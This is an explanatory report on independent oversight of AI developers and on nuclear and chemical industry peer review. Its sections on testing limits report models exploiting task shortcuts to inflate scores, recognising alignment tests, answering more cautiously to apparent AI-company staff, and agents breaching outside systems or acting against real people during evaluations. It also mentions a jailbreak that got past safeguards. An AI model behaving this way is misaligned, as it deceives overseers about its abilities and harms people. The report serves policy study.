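# Independent oversight bodies and the adoption of AI safety standards: what makes them effective

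## What independent oversight of AI developers means

Independent oversight of AI developers is scrutiny of the companies that build artificial intelligence by organisations those companies do not control. The overseer can be a government agency, a nonprofit research group, an auditing firm, or a body that an industry funds to police its own members. Other industries have long relied on such oversight. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh cite crash tests for cars, certification for aircraft and audits of public companies' accounts. They write that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on tests the companies produce or assessors the companies select. This slightly overstates the case, because government institutes in Britain and the United States also test some models,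 though largely by agreement with the developers.

Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Several of them publish safety frameworks that explain how they assess and limit severe risks. These frameworks describe what the companies intend to do, but outsiders usually have no way to find out whether staff follow them.

Interest in closing that gap grew sharply in 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a month in which AI companies disclosed that their agents had breached outside systems during testing, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down, and leading executives signed a voluntary safety accord with the US president. Attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills failed in the Senate, while some states moved ahead with their own rules.

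The resulting proposals vary widely. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a September 2026 post from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, lists audits of particular uses of AI, private organisations that certify models, a single central testing body, a government office that approves systems before release, and outside staff who work inside the companies. People often use "assessment", "evaluation", "audit" and "assurance" interchangeably for all of these. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, found the field fragmented and largely ad hoc.

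### The jobs an outside body can do

One job of oversight is to write standards. A safety standard is a stated practice or requirement that someone can check a developer's conduct or model against. "Take security seriously" does not qualify, because no finding could show that a company had broken it. Legislatures, agencies, technical committees, the companies themselves and the people who check compliance can all write standards.

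An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. The tester needs the model, enough time with it, and often a version without the usual safeguards. In a third-party audit, an outsider uses non-public information to check a company's claims and practices against a standard. An audit may include evaluations, but a model can do well in every test even if the company that built it ignores its own rules.

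The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body founded by leading developers, describes three functions for outside assessors. They can confirm a developer's claims, use different methods to test its safety conclusions, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. The Forum acknowledges that this last function is less about evaluating safety claims. A company that reports using outside assessors may therefore mean that it brought in extra help. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also distinguishes producing new facts about a model from analysing existing evidence. For example, an assessor may judge whether the conclusion of a company's risk report follows from its evidence without ever using the model.

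A body above the auditors can accredit them, meaning that it formally recognises them as competent and independent. Garcia and Siegel Singh would give this job to a federal clearinghouse, which would also handle the auditors' funding and assign them to audits.

Incident investigators trace something that has gone wrong back to its causes, and they need intact company records to do it. Transluce's *Governance* page describes a nonprofit that investigates incidents alongside its other research. A private group like this depends on what companies or others choose to share, while a public agency may have the legal power to demand information. The remaining job, enforcement, means penalizing violations, such as with a fine, a lost licence or a halt to a release. It usually requires public authority, although a contract or the rules of a membership body can also carry penalties.

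One overseer can do several of these jobs, and much of the debate over institutional design is about how to divide them. One popular proposal is for governments to authorise private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify AI developers. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which government sets standards in terms of outcomes, licensed organisations compete to verify that AI systems meet them, and companies choose whether to take part. Companies that do so get a mark of trust and greater legal clarity. Fathom campaigns for this model, so its account of how many others now support it deserves some caution.

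### How a practice reaches daily use

For example, a rule might require developers to monitor their training runs. A model in training may write and run code for hours, and sometimes it does things nobody intended. Monitoring means using software, often a second AI model, to check what the first model is doing and alert a person when something looks wrong.

When a researcher first proposes the practice, outsiders can judge the argument for it but have no conduct to inspect. To turn the proposal into a standard, someone has to decide which runs it covers, what behaviour triggers an alert, how soon a person must review the alert and how long the company keeps the records. Outsiders can then check the standard for gaps. For instance, a standard that covers "major training runs" may leave out a short experiment on a very capable model.

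Next, a developer writes the rule into its safety framework or internal handbook. If the policy is public, anyone can compare it with the standard without access to the company. Adoption means that the company follows the practice in its daily work, so publishing a policy is not enough. The system that launches runs has to turn on the monitor every time, even for a small job started with an old script. The monitor also has to work, and somebody has to read its alerts.

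An auditor needs inside access to check this last step. The auditor could compare the computing cluster's own record of every run with the monitor's logs. Any run that appears only in the cluster's record was not monitored. The auditor could also pick some alerts and ask who read them and when, or plant bad behaviour and see whether it triggers an alert. Testing the finished model would reveal none of this. Even if these checks found no problems, they would show only that monitoring had been adopted, since a monitor can cover every run and still miss serious bad behaviour.

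The complete list of runs makes such an audit possible. New York City's experience with hiring software shows the problem when outsiders have no equivalent. A 2021 city law, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have them independently audited each year for race and gender bias. Employers must publish the audit report and include a notice with the job listing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

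Those figures do not prove mass disobedience, because employers have considerable room to decide whether their tool falls under the law. A missing report may mean that an employer broke the rule or that the rule did not apply, which is the "null compliance" of the title. The Center for Democracy and Technology concludes that the city scoped its law too narrowly to change much of what employers do. After a later audit criticized the law's enforcement, the law firm DLA Piper told clients in *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) to expect more investigations and higher penalties, up to $1,500 per violation per day. The city could already impose those penalties but had lacked a reliable way to find the employers who owed them.

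### What independence consists of

An overseer's independence depends on how it is appointed, funded and given access, and on whether it can publish an unwelcome finding and keep its position afterward, so even an honest evaluator can lack independence.

Who appoints the assessor matters because a developer that picks its own can pick a lenient one. Fathom reports that Anthropic, itself a developer, says in its policy framework that "self-assessment is not enough" and asks for safeguards against companies shopping for lenient evaluators. The clearinghouse that Garcia and Siegel Singh propose would assign auditors to audits, so developers would not choose their own.

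Financial independence is harder to achieve. Charities have paid for much of the outside assessment so far, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls that support unpredictable and too small. The plan would have frontier developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gathering the first contributions. Assessors would depend less on any one company, but the industry would still provide the money and, through the Forum, bring the donors together. Charitable funding can also compromise independence, according to Bak-Coleman (2026) in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. The essay criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations that Transluce founded and chairs. Bak-Coleman links many of them to donors in the effective altruism movement, some with ties to AI companies, and to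 staff who have moved between the companies and the groups that assess them.

External evaluators depend on developers for access, and no funding rule removes that dependence. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that evaluators often get limited use of the model, limited information and little time, which can weaken their results. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* describes similar barriers to accessing systems and documents. When developers can choose whether to grant access again, evaluators who hope to return have a reason to soften their reports. Some groups depend less on these relationships than others. In the discussion under the LessWrong post on third-party assessment, a member of the research group Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would hurt the group but would not threaten its existence.

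The AI Evaluator Forum has tried to write rules for independence. In December 2025, it published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations. On September 18, 2026, it published an open letter in which more than 200 signatories asked all frontier developers to embed independent evaluators. According to an AI-generated Chinese news brief, DoNews' *AI评估机构论坛发布第三方风险评估最低标准* (2026), these evaluators would have the same access to data, systems and premises as employees, a direct line to the board, freedom to publish and legal protection against retaliation.

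Bak-Coleman compares these embedded evaluators with the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. A resident inspector works for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so the plant's owner cannot dismiss the inspector or end the arrangement. The proposal is weaker on this point, because an evaluator who enters an AI company under contract has no such protection unless the contract or a law provides it.

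The rules for individual evaluators have gaps too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The essay gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator who, halfway through an assessment, receives a job offer from the company at four times his salary. These gaps are real, and they show that conflicts of interest could pass the check, but not that any evaluator has slanted a finding. Closing them would also make qualified evaluators harder to find, since many of the people who understand how a frontier developer works probably learned it by working for one.

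Bogen (2025), writing for the Center for Democracy and Technology, advises matching the degree of independence to the goal of the assessment. A developer looking for faults before a release can reasonably use a contractor, while a public claim that a model is safe calls for an assessor with less stake in the result. Independence from partisan influence also matters. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have left US federal agencies more open to such influence, and they want Congress to design the clearinghouse to account for this.

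### Seven questions for each case

Outside oversight takes such different forms that comparing cases requires asking the same things of each.

1. Who sets the standard? A developer that writes its own can draft one it already meets. Without any standard, each assessor picks a yardstick and nobody can compare the results.
2. Who chooses and pays the checker? One party may do both, or the law may separate them.
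3. What may the checker see? The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access, which, as Charnock and colleagues point out, it does not define. Some proposals attach a graded assurance level to each audit, so that readers know how much confidence its access and depth can support.
4. Who learns the result? It may go to the company's managers, its board, a regulator or the public. Bogen also wants assessors to disclose their methods, without which a reader cannot tell a searching test from a light one.
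5. What follows a bad finding? The answer ranges from nothing at all to an order to stop, and a penalty on paper counts for little if nobody imposes it.
6. Who checks the checker? Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* observes that other assurance professions took decades to build the institutions that make them credible. Governments have begun to take up the problem for AI. The European Union's AI Office held a workshop on evaluators' competence and independence, which the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents, and the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers how to support a high-quality assurance market.
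7. Did practice change? This is the outcome that matters and the hardest to establish. A company may adopt a practice after an audit because of the audit, or because it had planned to anyway. Good evidence needs a record of what the company did beforehand and, ideally, a similar company that nobody audited.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* sets out eight factors, which the Center's companion post, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), describes as necessary for outside assessment to be effective. These factors are conditions for a policymaker to meet in advance, whereas the seven questions apply to an existing arrangement, and the last is about what it achieved.

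The seven questions only partly cover the dangers the Center warns of. The Center thinks a badly built system could overlook the most consequential ways that AI causes harm, or neglect the harms that most affect people. The question of who sets the standard bears on this indirectly, because whoever writes a standard decides what it covers. But an overseer could have secure funding, full access and the power to fine, and still focus on the wrong risk. The New York law had a mandate, a publication rule and penalties, but its narrow scope undercut them.

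The Center also warns that assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. That is a reason for the fifth question to cover what follows a good finding as well as a bad one. Under the IVO model, a company that passes gains legal clarity. If the check was shallow, the certificate could help shield the company from legal claims by people its model harmed.

Oversight also faces a technical difficulty. The Center calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend, and it sees little agreement about what the main risks are or how they would arise. If a test were independent, well funded and open to the public but measured the wrong thing, an assessor could ask all seven questions without discovering the problem. An auditor can determine whether a monitor was switched on for every training run by comparing two lists, but no comparable procedure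 exists for determining whether the resulting model is safe to release.

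## Is adoption or technical capacity the limit?

People who want stronger oversight disagree about what most limits AI safety. Some think developers already know many useful practices but don't follow them consistently. Others think the existing practices and tests are too weak, so even an overseer with full legal powers would have little worth enforcing. The answer affects whether money should go to inspection and enforcement or to research on better practices and tests.

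### Why known practices go unused

A safety practice takes staff time and computing power, and it can delay a release. The company bears the full expense, but most of the benefit goes to the public. A rival that skips the practice saves money and may release its model sooner. Customers usually cannot tell which companies follow the practice, so a careful company earns little credit for it. Even engineers who sincerely want to monitor every training run may put it off each time a deadline approaches.

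Publishing more information would help only partly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that many of the relevant details should stay confidential and that interpreting them takes expert judgment. It calls for independent auditors who can review these details in private.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

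The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions about risk and who checks them. A company that copied the best provisions would score 75% there, while the median score was 20%. In risk analysis, which includes setting a maximum acceptable risk and measuring whether a model exceeds it, the figures were 39% and 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may have an adoption problem, because banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors. Progress in risk analysis may instead require innovation, because good methods may not yet exist. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, which requires no scientific advance.

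These scores are based on companies' documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. The criteria are also deliberately strict, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House first secured in 2023. It used 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple scored 13%, and the average was 53%. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, and eleven scored zero on this measure.

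Companies got no credit for anything they kept private, and there are good reasons to keep security arrangements private. The 17% therefore measures only what outsiders could confirm, and the companies may have done much more. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor the commitments. The public record also does not show whether the commitments changed what the companies did.

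More recently, companies have withdrawn some of their promises. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades depend on the reviewers' judgment and partly on the institute's own views, since one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The specific findings are more useful. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold, and some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have a durable alternative.

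Readers of the frameworks may not notice when a commitment changes. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of material changes, the company did not state in its own account of the revision that the commitment, or others of its kind, had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% if mentioning a change without its direction counts as disclosure. Companies left 70% of weakenings unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu used a language model for the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact figures are uncertain. The problem is easy to fix, however. Anthropic now publishes a marked-up copy of each revision to its main framework, and any company could do the same with a word processor.

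This evidence shows uneven promises and disclosure more clearly than uneven daily practice, which outsiders have rarely examined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there are no standardised external audits of compliance with the frameworks. Outsiders do occasionally get access. In October 2026, for example, the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error.

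### When a company will adopt a practice

A simple formula, offered only as an illustration, shows how tests, reporting and penalties fit together. A company adopts a practice when

C < B + q × d × S

C is the cost of the practice to the company, and B is the company's own benefit from it, such as fewer embarrassing failures. If the company does not adopt the practice, q is the chance that a check detects this, d is the chance that someone reports the finding and acts on it, and S is the resulting loss, such as a fine, a delayed release or departing customers.

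Suppose monitoring every training run costs a company $10 million a year and brings it $4 million in benefits. The company will adopt monitoring only if the expected loss from skipping it, q × d × S, exceeds the $6 million net cost. The table shows several combinations, with dollar amounts in millions.

| Situation | q | d | S | q × d × S | Adopts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak check, some follow-up | 0.2 | 0.3 | 50 | 3 | No |
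| Much better check, same follow-up | 0.8 | 0.3 | 50 | 12 | Yes |
| Perfect check, almost no follow-up | 1 | 0.05 | 50 | 2.5 | No |
| Perfect check, full follow-up, small loss | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | No |
| Very weak check, full follow-up, large loss | 0.02 | 1 | 200 | 4 | No |

A better check raises only q, and because the terms multiply, its effect depends on d and S. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.8 changes the company's decision if somebody acts on 30% of findings. If somebody acts on only 5%, the company is better off skipping the practice even when the check is perfect, and if d or S is zero, better checks have no effect. The effect of raising d or S likewise depends on q. With q at 0.02, the loss would have to exceed $300 million to change the decision, even if the authorities acted on every finding. New York City's hiring law, which had penalties but no reliable way to find violators, resembles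 the last row.

Much of the current enthusiasm for outside testing concerns q. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. She would add channels for reporting failed checks to outsiders and a duty to fix what the checks find. Fathom compared the consequences in three American proposals from 2026. A draft federal bill would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a dangerous deployment, Anthropic would let the government block one, and OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role. California already allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of a developer's own framework, though one such fine a year would not change the decision in this example. The Future of Life Institute relies on reputation instead, hoping to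 shame the laggards by making companies' practices comparable. Its reviewers work mostly from public material and companies' own survey answers, which keeps q low for anything that happens in private.

The formula so far assumes that a check never wrongly flags a company that has adopted the practice. If it does so with probability f, the company risks the penalty either way, and the condition becomes C < B + (q − f) × d × S. For example, a check that flags 60% of companies that skip the practice and 50% of those that follow it adds only $5 million of incentive, even with certain follow-up and a $50 million loss. That is too little in this example. If the two rates are equal, no penalty gives a company a reason to adopt.

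Tests can still change a company's behaviour without any penalty when the company wants to know the results. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, cannot compel a company to share one. The institute has nevertheless identified dozens of vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits testing by the institute and its American counterpart with concrete improvements to OpenAI's systems. A company has its own reasons to repair a safeguard that a tester has broken, so such a finding raises B. A finding is less likely to raise B for a practice the company would rather avoid, such as delaying a release.

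### How rivals change the cost

Part of C is direct cost, such as staff and computers, and part is the business a company loses to rivals that skip the practice. Suppose the practice costs each of five similar developers $2 million directly, plus $2 million for every rival that skips it. The first to adopt would face a cost of $10 million, as in the table. With B at $4 million and an expected loss of $3 million, none of them would adopt the practice.

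If a law compels two of the five to adopt, each of the other three has two rivals that follow the practice and two that skip it, so its cost would be $6 million. That is below the $7 million on the other side of the formula, so it adopts too. Once all five have adopted, the cost to each falls to $2 million, which is less than the private benefit, so all five would keep following the practice even if the checks stopped.

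This result depends on skipping becoming less profitable as more rivals adopt. The opposite may be true for a pause in training, since a company that carried on while everyone else stopped could take the lead. C would then rise with each rival that joined, and the checks would have to stay strict for as long as the pause lasted.

Companies' own documents show that they consider rivals when they set their standards. In the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, and Google DeepMind allowed itself to weigh a model's added risk relative to competitors. A company acting alone has no good option. If it relaxes its safeguards, clauses like these give the others grounds to follow. But the Frontier Model Forum counters, as Stelling and colleagues also report, that fixed thresholds could put a careful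 developer at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, every such offer depended on several companies in several countries stopping at the same time on verifiable terms, and none offered to stop first. An outside body could help without punishing anyone, by giving each company reliable evidence of what the others are doing.

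### Why good checks may not be available

All of this assumes that a check can detect what matters, which is doubtful for many questions about a model's behaviour. OpenAI's guidance, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), sets out many of the reasons. Results depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry failed steps. They also depend on how long the tester lets the model work. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget for simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have understated the danger, and OpenAI recommends calling such results a lower bound.

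The results of safeguard tests also depend on the tester's methods. The institute's experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build a custom harness for attacking GPT-5.5. They found a single method that got past the safeguards across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. A tester who relied on simpler prompts might have missed it.

Scores can also be too high. METR estimates how long a task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time the task would take a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded on some tasks by exploiting shortcuts instead of doing the work, and removing those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

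Other tests become too easy to measure the full extent of models' abilities, because models solve nearly every task in them. The Future of Life Institute describes this as increasingly common in the first half of 2026.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The evaluation group Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose by giving it reason to think that high scores might lead to its losing knowledge or not being released. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison condition. Its good behaviour in the test may therefore not predict how it behaves when nothing suggests a test.

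Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Transluce found a related effect when it changed who the user appeared to be but kept the task the same. The differences were small on average, but models tended to give more cautious answers to users who appeared to work for AI companies. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. Krywko's interviewees disagreed about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants to sample a model's work when it does not detect that it is being watched. Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt objects that sampling does not let anyone anticipate new problems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the UK AI Security Institute's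 own tests, many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

OpenAI mainly asks for fuller reporting. It wants evaluators to state whether they are measuring a capability, testing safeguards or comparing systems, because each purpose calls for a different setup. It also wants them to describe the model, the harness and the budget, and to explain how they checked for shortcuts, refusals, leaked answers, faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance. OpenAI has an interest in these rules, since outsiders test its models, and it asks them to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its own product. Still, much of the advice would make alarming results more likely, because it encourages testers to try harder. The guidance leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, which is where evaluation is weakest.

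Even good methods need people who can use them. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and that auditors need to talk to staff because receiving a million documents helps them no more than receiving none. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors, acknowledges that frontier companies have much of the relevant expertise. By publication, one author had moved to Anthropic and one adviser to OpenAI. The UK institute pays less than the private sector, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that it has still recruited top technical talent.

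Testing has also become hazardous. During one of the AI Security Institute's cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained action against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident, which it reported in August, and was ready to resume most evaluation work around October 1. Later that month, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that developers urgently needed new ones.

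More funding and access would ease some of these limits. Evaluators with larger budgets can run longer tests, and those who can read a model's reasoning can look for signs that the model detects the tests. The apparent lack of technical capacity is therefore partly a failure to give evaluators enough funding and access. Other limits would remain because the methods needed to overcome them have not been invented.

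### Which practices each argument fits

The adoption argument holds for practices that people already understand and that an auditor can check against records. Clear examples are internal audit, marked-up revisions of safety frameworks, and a rule that outside evaluators may publish without interference. Protecting model weights mostly fits too, because much of it is ordinary cybersecurity, although an auditor would need confidential access to check it. For these practices, q is low mainly because companies have not let anyone check, so access would raise q faster than research would.

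Technical capacity is the limit where nobody yet knows how to do the work well. All twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders can verify. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. A regulator could fine companies for lacking such measures, but they would probably respond with more documents, because they have no proven measures to adopt. Capacity is also the limit in certifying that a model will behave well when it detects no monitoring. A test for this might flag safe and unsafe models at nearly the same rate, in which case a larger penalty would do little except punish companies at random.

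For tests of dangerous capabilities, whether adoption or technical capacity is the limit depends on the result. A tester who gets a model to break into a simulated network has shown that the model can do it, but a tester who fails may have stopped too early. An overseer can reasonably require these tests now, set a minimum budget for them and act on alarming results, but it should not treat a reassuring result as proof of safety.

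Both adoption and technical capacity limit the monitoring of training runs. A company could start monitoring every run this year, but research is still needed to establish whether the monitor would catch a capable model that hides what it is doing. If models keep getting harder to monitor, companies that adopt the practice late will get less protection from it.

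## Industry peer review in nuclear power and chemicals

Two American industries set up their own oversight after disasters that discredited every company in them. Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Chemical makers adopted the Responsible Care programme after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Both rely on peer pressure among companies. INPO has a much better reputation, but researchers have tested Responsible Care far more rigorously.

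### How INPO inspects a plant

The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects reactors. In a meeting the NRC transcribed, INPO's founders explained that the industry "had equated safety with compliance with regulation". INPO was meant to hold plants to a higher standard than the law did. It also works on corporate performance, which the NRC doesn't typically get into, according to an INPO executive interviewed in *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026). Utilities pay for INPO, and their chief executives sit on its board. INPO has 300 staff, plus about 60 people on loan from the industry.

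After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies. The commission found that a team of about 20 people inspected each nuclear site every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors and a third were on loan for 18 to 24 months. The others joined for a single inspection and could not come from the utility under review. The team spent two weeks studying data the plant had sent ahead, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing its report and going over it with INPO's president.

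Each site then received a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had scored a 4 had to explain the grade at the meeting. About 40% of sites scored 1 and 40 to 50% scored 2. INPO shared the results only with the utilities' chief executives and site managers. It sent useful lessons to other plants with the site's name removed.

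The grades also matter to insurers. Ellis, a former head of INPO, says insurance rates help hold utilities to account, along with the grades and pressure from the industry. Devanney, a blogger who much prefers INPO to the NRC, writes that a US plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a public regulator with its own inspectors, backs up the peer reviews run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In 1991 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the NRC could read INPO's reports but did not use them in place of its own inspections. The NRC did sometimes withhold a safety notice when INPO had already warned the industry. INPO's accreditation of training programmes is tied directly to regulation. A five-member panel decides each case, with three members required to come from outside the nuclear utilities,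 and the NRC reviews the process every year.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's dealings with a failing plant are usually private, but one case reached the public record. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent a 12-page letter to a committee of directors at Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on the company's behalf, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues".

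Pate's chronology starts in December 1984, when INPO inspectors found clear evidence of decline and told the company's two top executives. INPO returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a grade of 5. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, records that INPO counted 431 shortfalls there, 141 of them involving staff performance. Management was defensive. Pate wrote to the chief executive again, met him privately and sent a team to check on progress. After an inspection in October 1986, INPO raised the grade to 4.

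On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reports that the NRC acted on a tip and found that this had gone on for at least five months, so it had begun by about the time INPO was raising the plant's grade. INPO had correctly identified weak supervision and poor standards, but operators are unlikely to sleep on duty during a visit by 20 people that they have prepared for. The tip came from General Electric engineers whom the company had placed on every shift to make the operators more professional. They told management first, without success, and then went to the NRC.

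Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after receiving a grade of 5, which triggers a shutdown according to the oil spill commission's account. The plant's insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, did not prevent the decline either. Since November 1984, the company had allowed INPO to send the insurer every evaluation report, as a condition of its insurance. In the adoption formula, INPO had a fairly high q for the plant's general condition, but d × S stayed too low to make management act until the NRC stepped in.

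INPO was more useful after the shutdown. Philadelphia Electric drew up a recovery plan that mostly blamed the plant's operators. INPO told the directors that the plan might well win the NRC's approval to restart, but that any improvement was unlikely to last because head office had not changed. A panel of five industry figures agreed. The NRC, which had its own doubts, also rejected the company's account.

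Even then, the company at first refused to let INPO read the interviews from an internal investigation, and gave way only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts. The interviews described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. In his letter, Pate called for major changes in the corporate culture and for senior people to be held accountable. He also asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the chairman of the NRC.

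By the end of that month the company had hired 29 people from outside and was looking for an outsider to run its nuclear division. The NRC's fine of $1.25 million was the largest in its history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that when the commissioners voted to let the plant restart in April 1989, their staff said the changes had reached the "root causes". The NRC compelled the company to act, and INPO used the shutdown to press for deeper changes than management had wanted.

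### Davis-Besse and the safety record

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the acid had gone through 165 mm of carbon steel, leaving only 6.35 mm of stainless steel. GAO called it the most serious safety issue at a US commercial plant since Three Mile Island. The acid had leaked from cracked tubes, and the NRC had let the owner postpone the shutdown needed to check for such cracks.

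Nuclear Engineering International reported that NRC inspectors later found signs of the corrosion going back to at least 1998, and several occasions when the owner could have caught it. An NRC task force faulted the owner for neglecting safety and concluded that the owner, the nuclear industry and the NRC itself had all failed to properly review relevant experience from other plants.

This last finding reflects badly on INPO, because sharing lessons among plants is central to its work. At Peach Bottom, INPO saw trouble but could not get the company to act, whereas at Davis-Besse the layers of oversight all missed the same problem. A second overseer adds little protection if it relies on the same reports and assumptions as the first.

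The industry's record since 1979 looks good. No site received a 5 between the late 1980s and the oil spill commission's report in 2011. In early 2026, almost 70% of the stations INPO follows, including some abroad, were in the category that needs the least attention, and INPO wants 90% there by 2030. It also aims to halve the number of events that could lead to more serious ones over the ten years from 2020, and says the industry has beaten its target every year. The NRC's figures are also reassuring. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors* (Davies, 2026) reports that five reactors fell into the second of the agency's five categories for 2025.

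No one can say how much of this is due to INPO. Every US nuclear utility belongs to it, so there is no comparison group. The NRC also changed its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained decades of experience, and owners earn more from reactors that run reliably. People also judge INPO by grades it awards and targets it sets. Severe accidents are so rare that even a long period without one is weak evidence for any single cause.

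### Responsible Care

Canada's chemical industry began the Responsible Care programme in 1985. The main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1989 and required every member to join. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies, but set no limits on emissions. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices.

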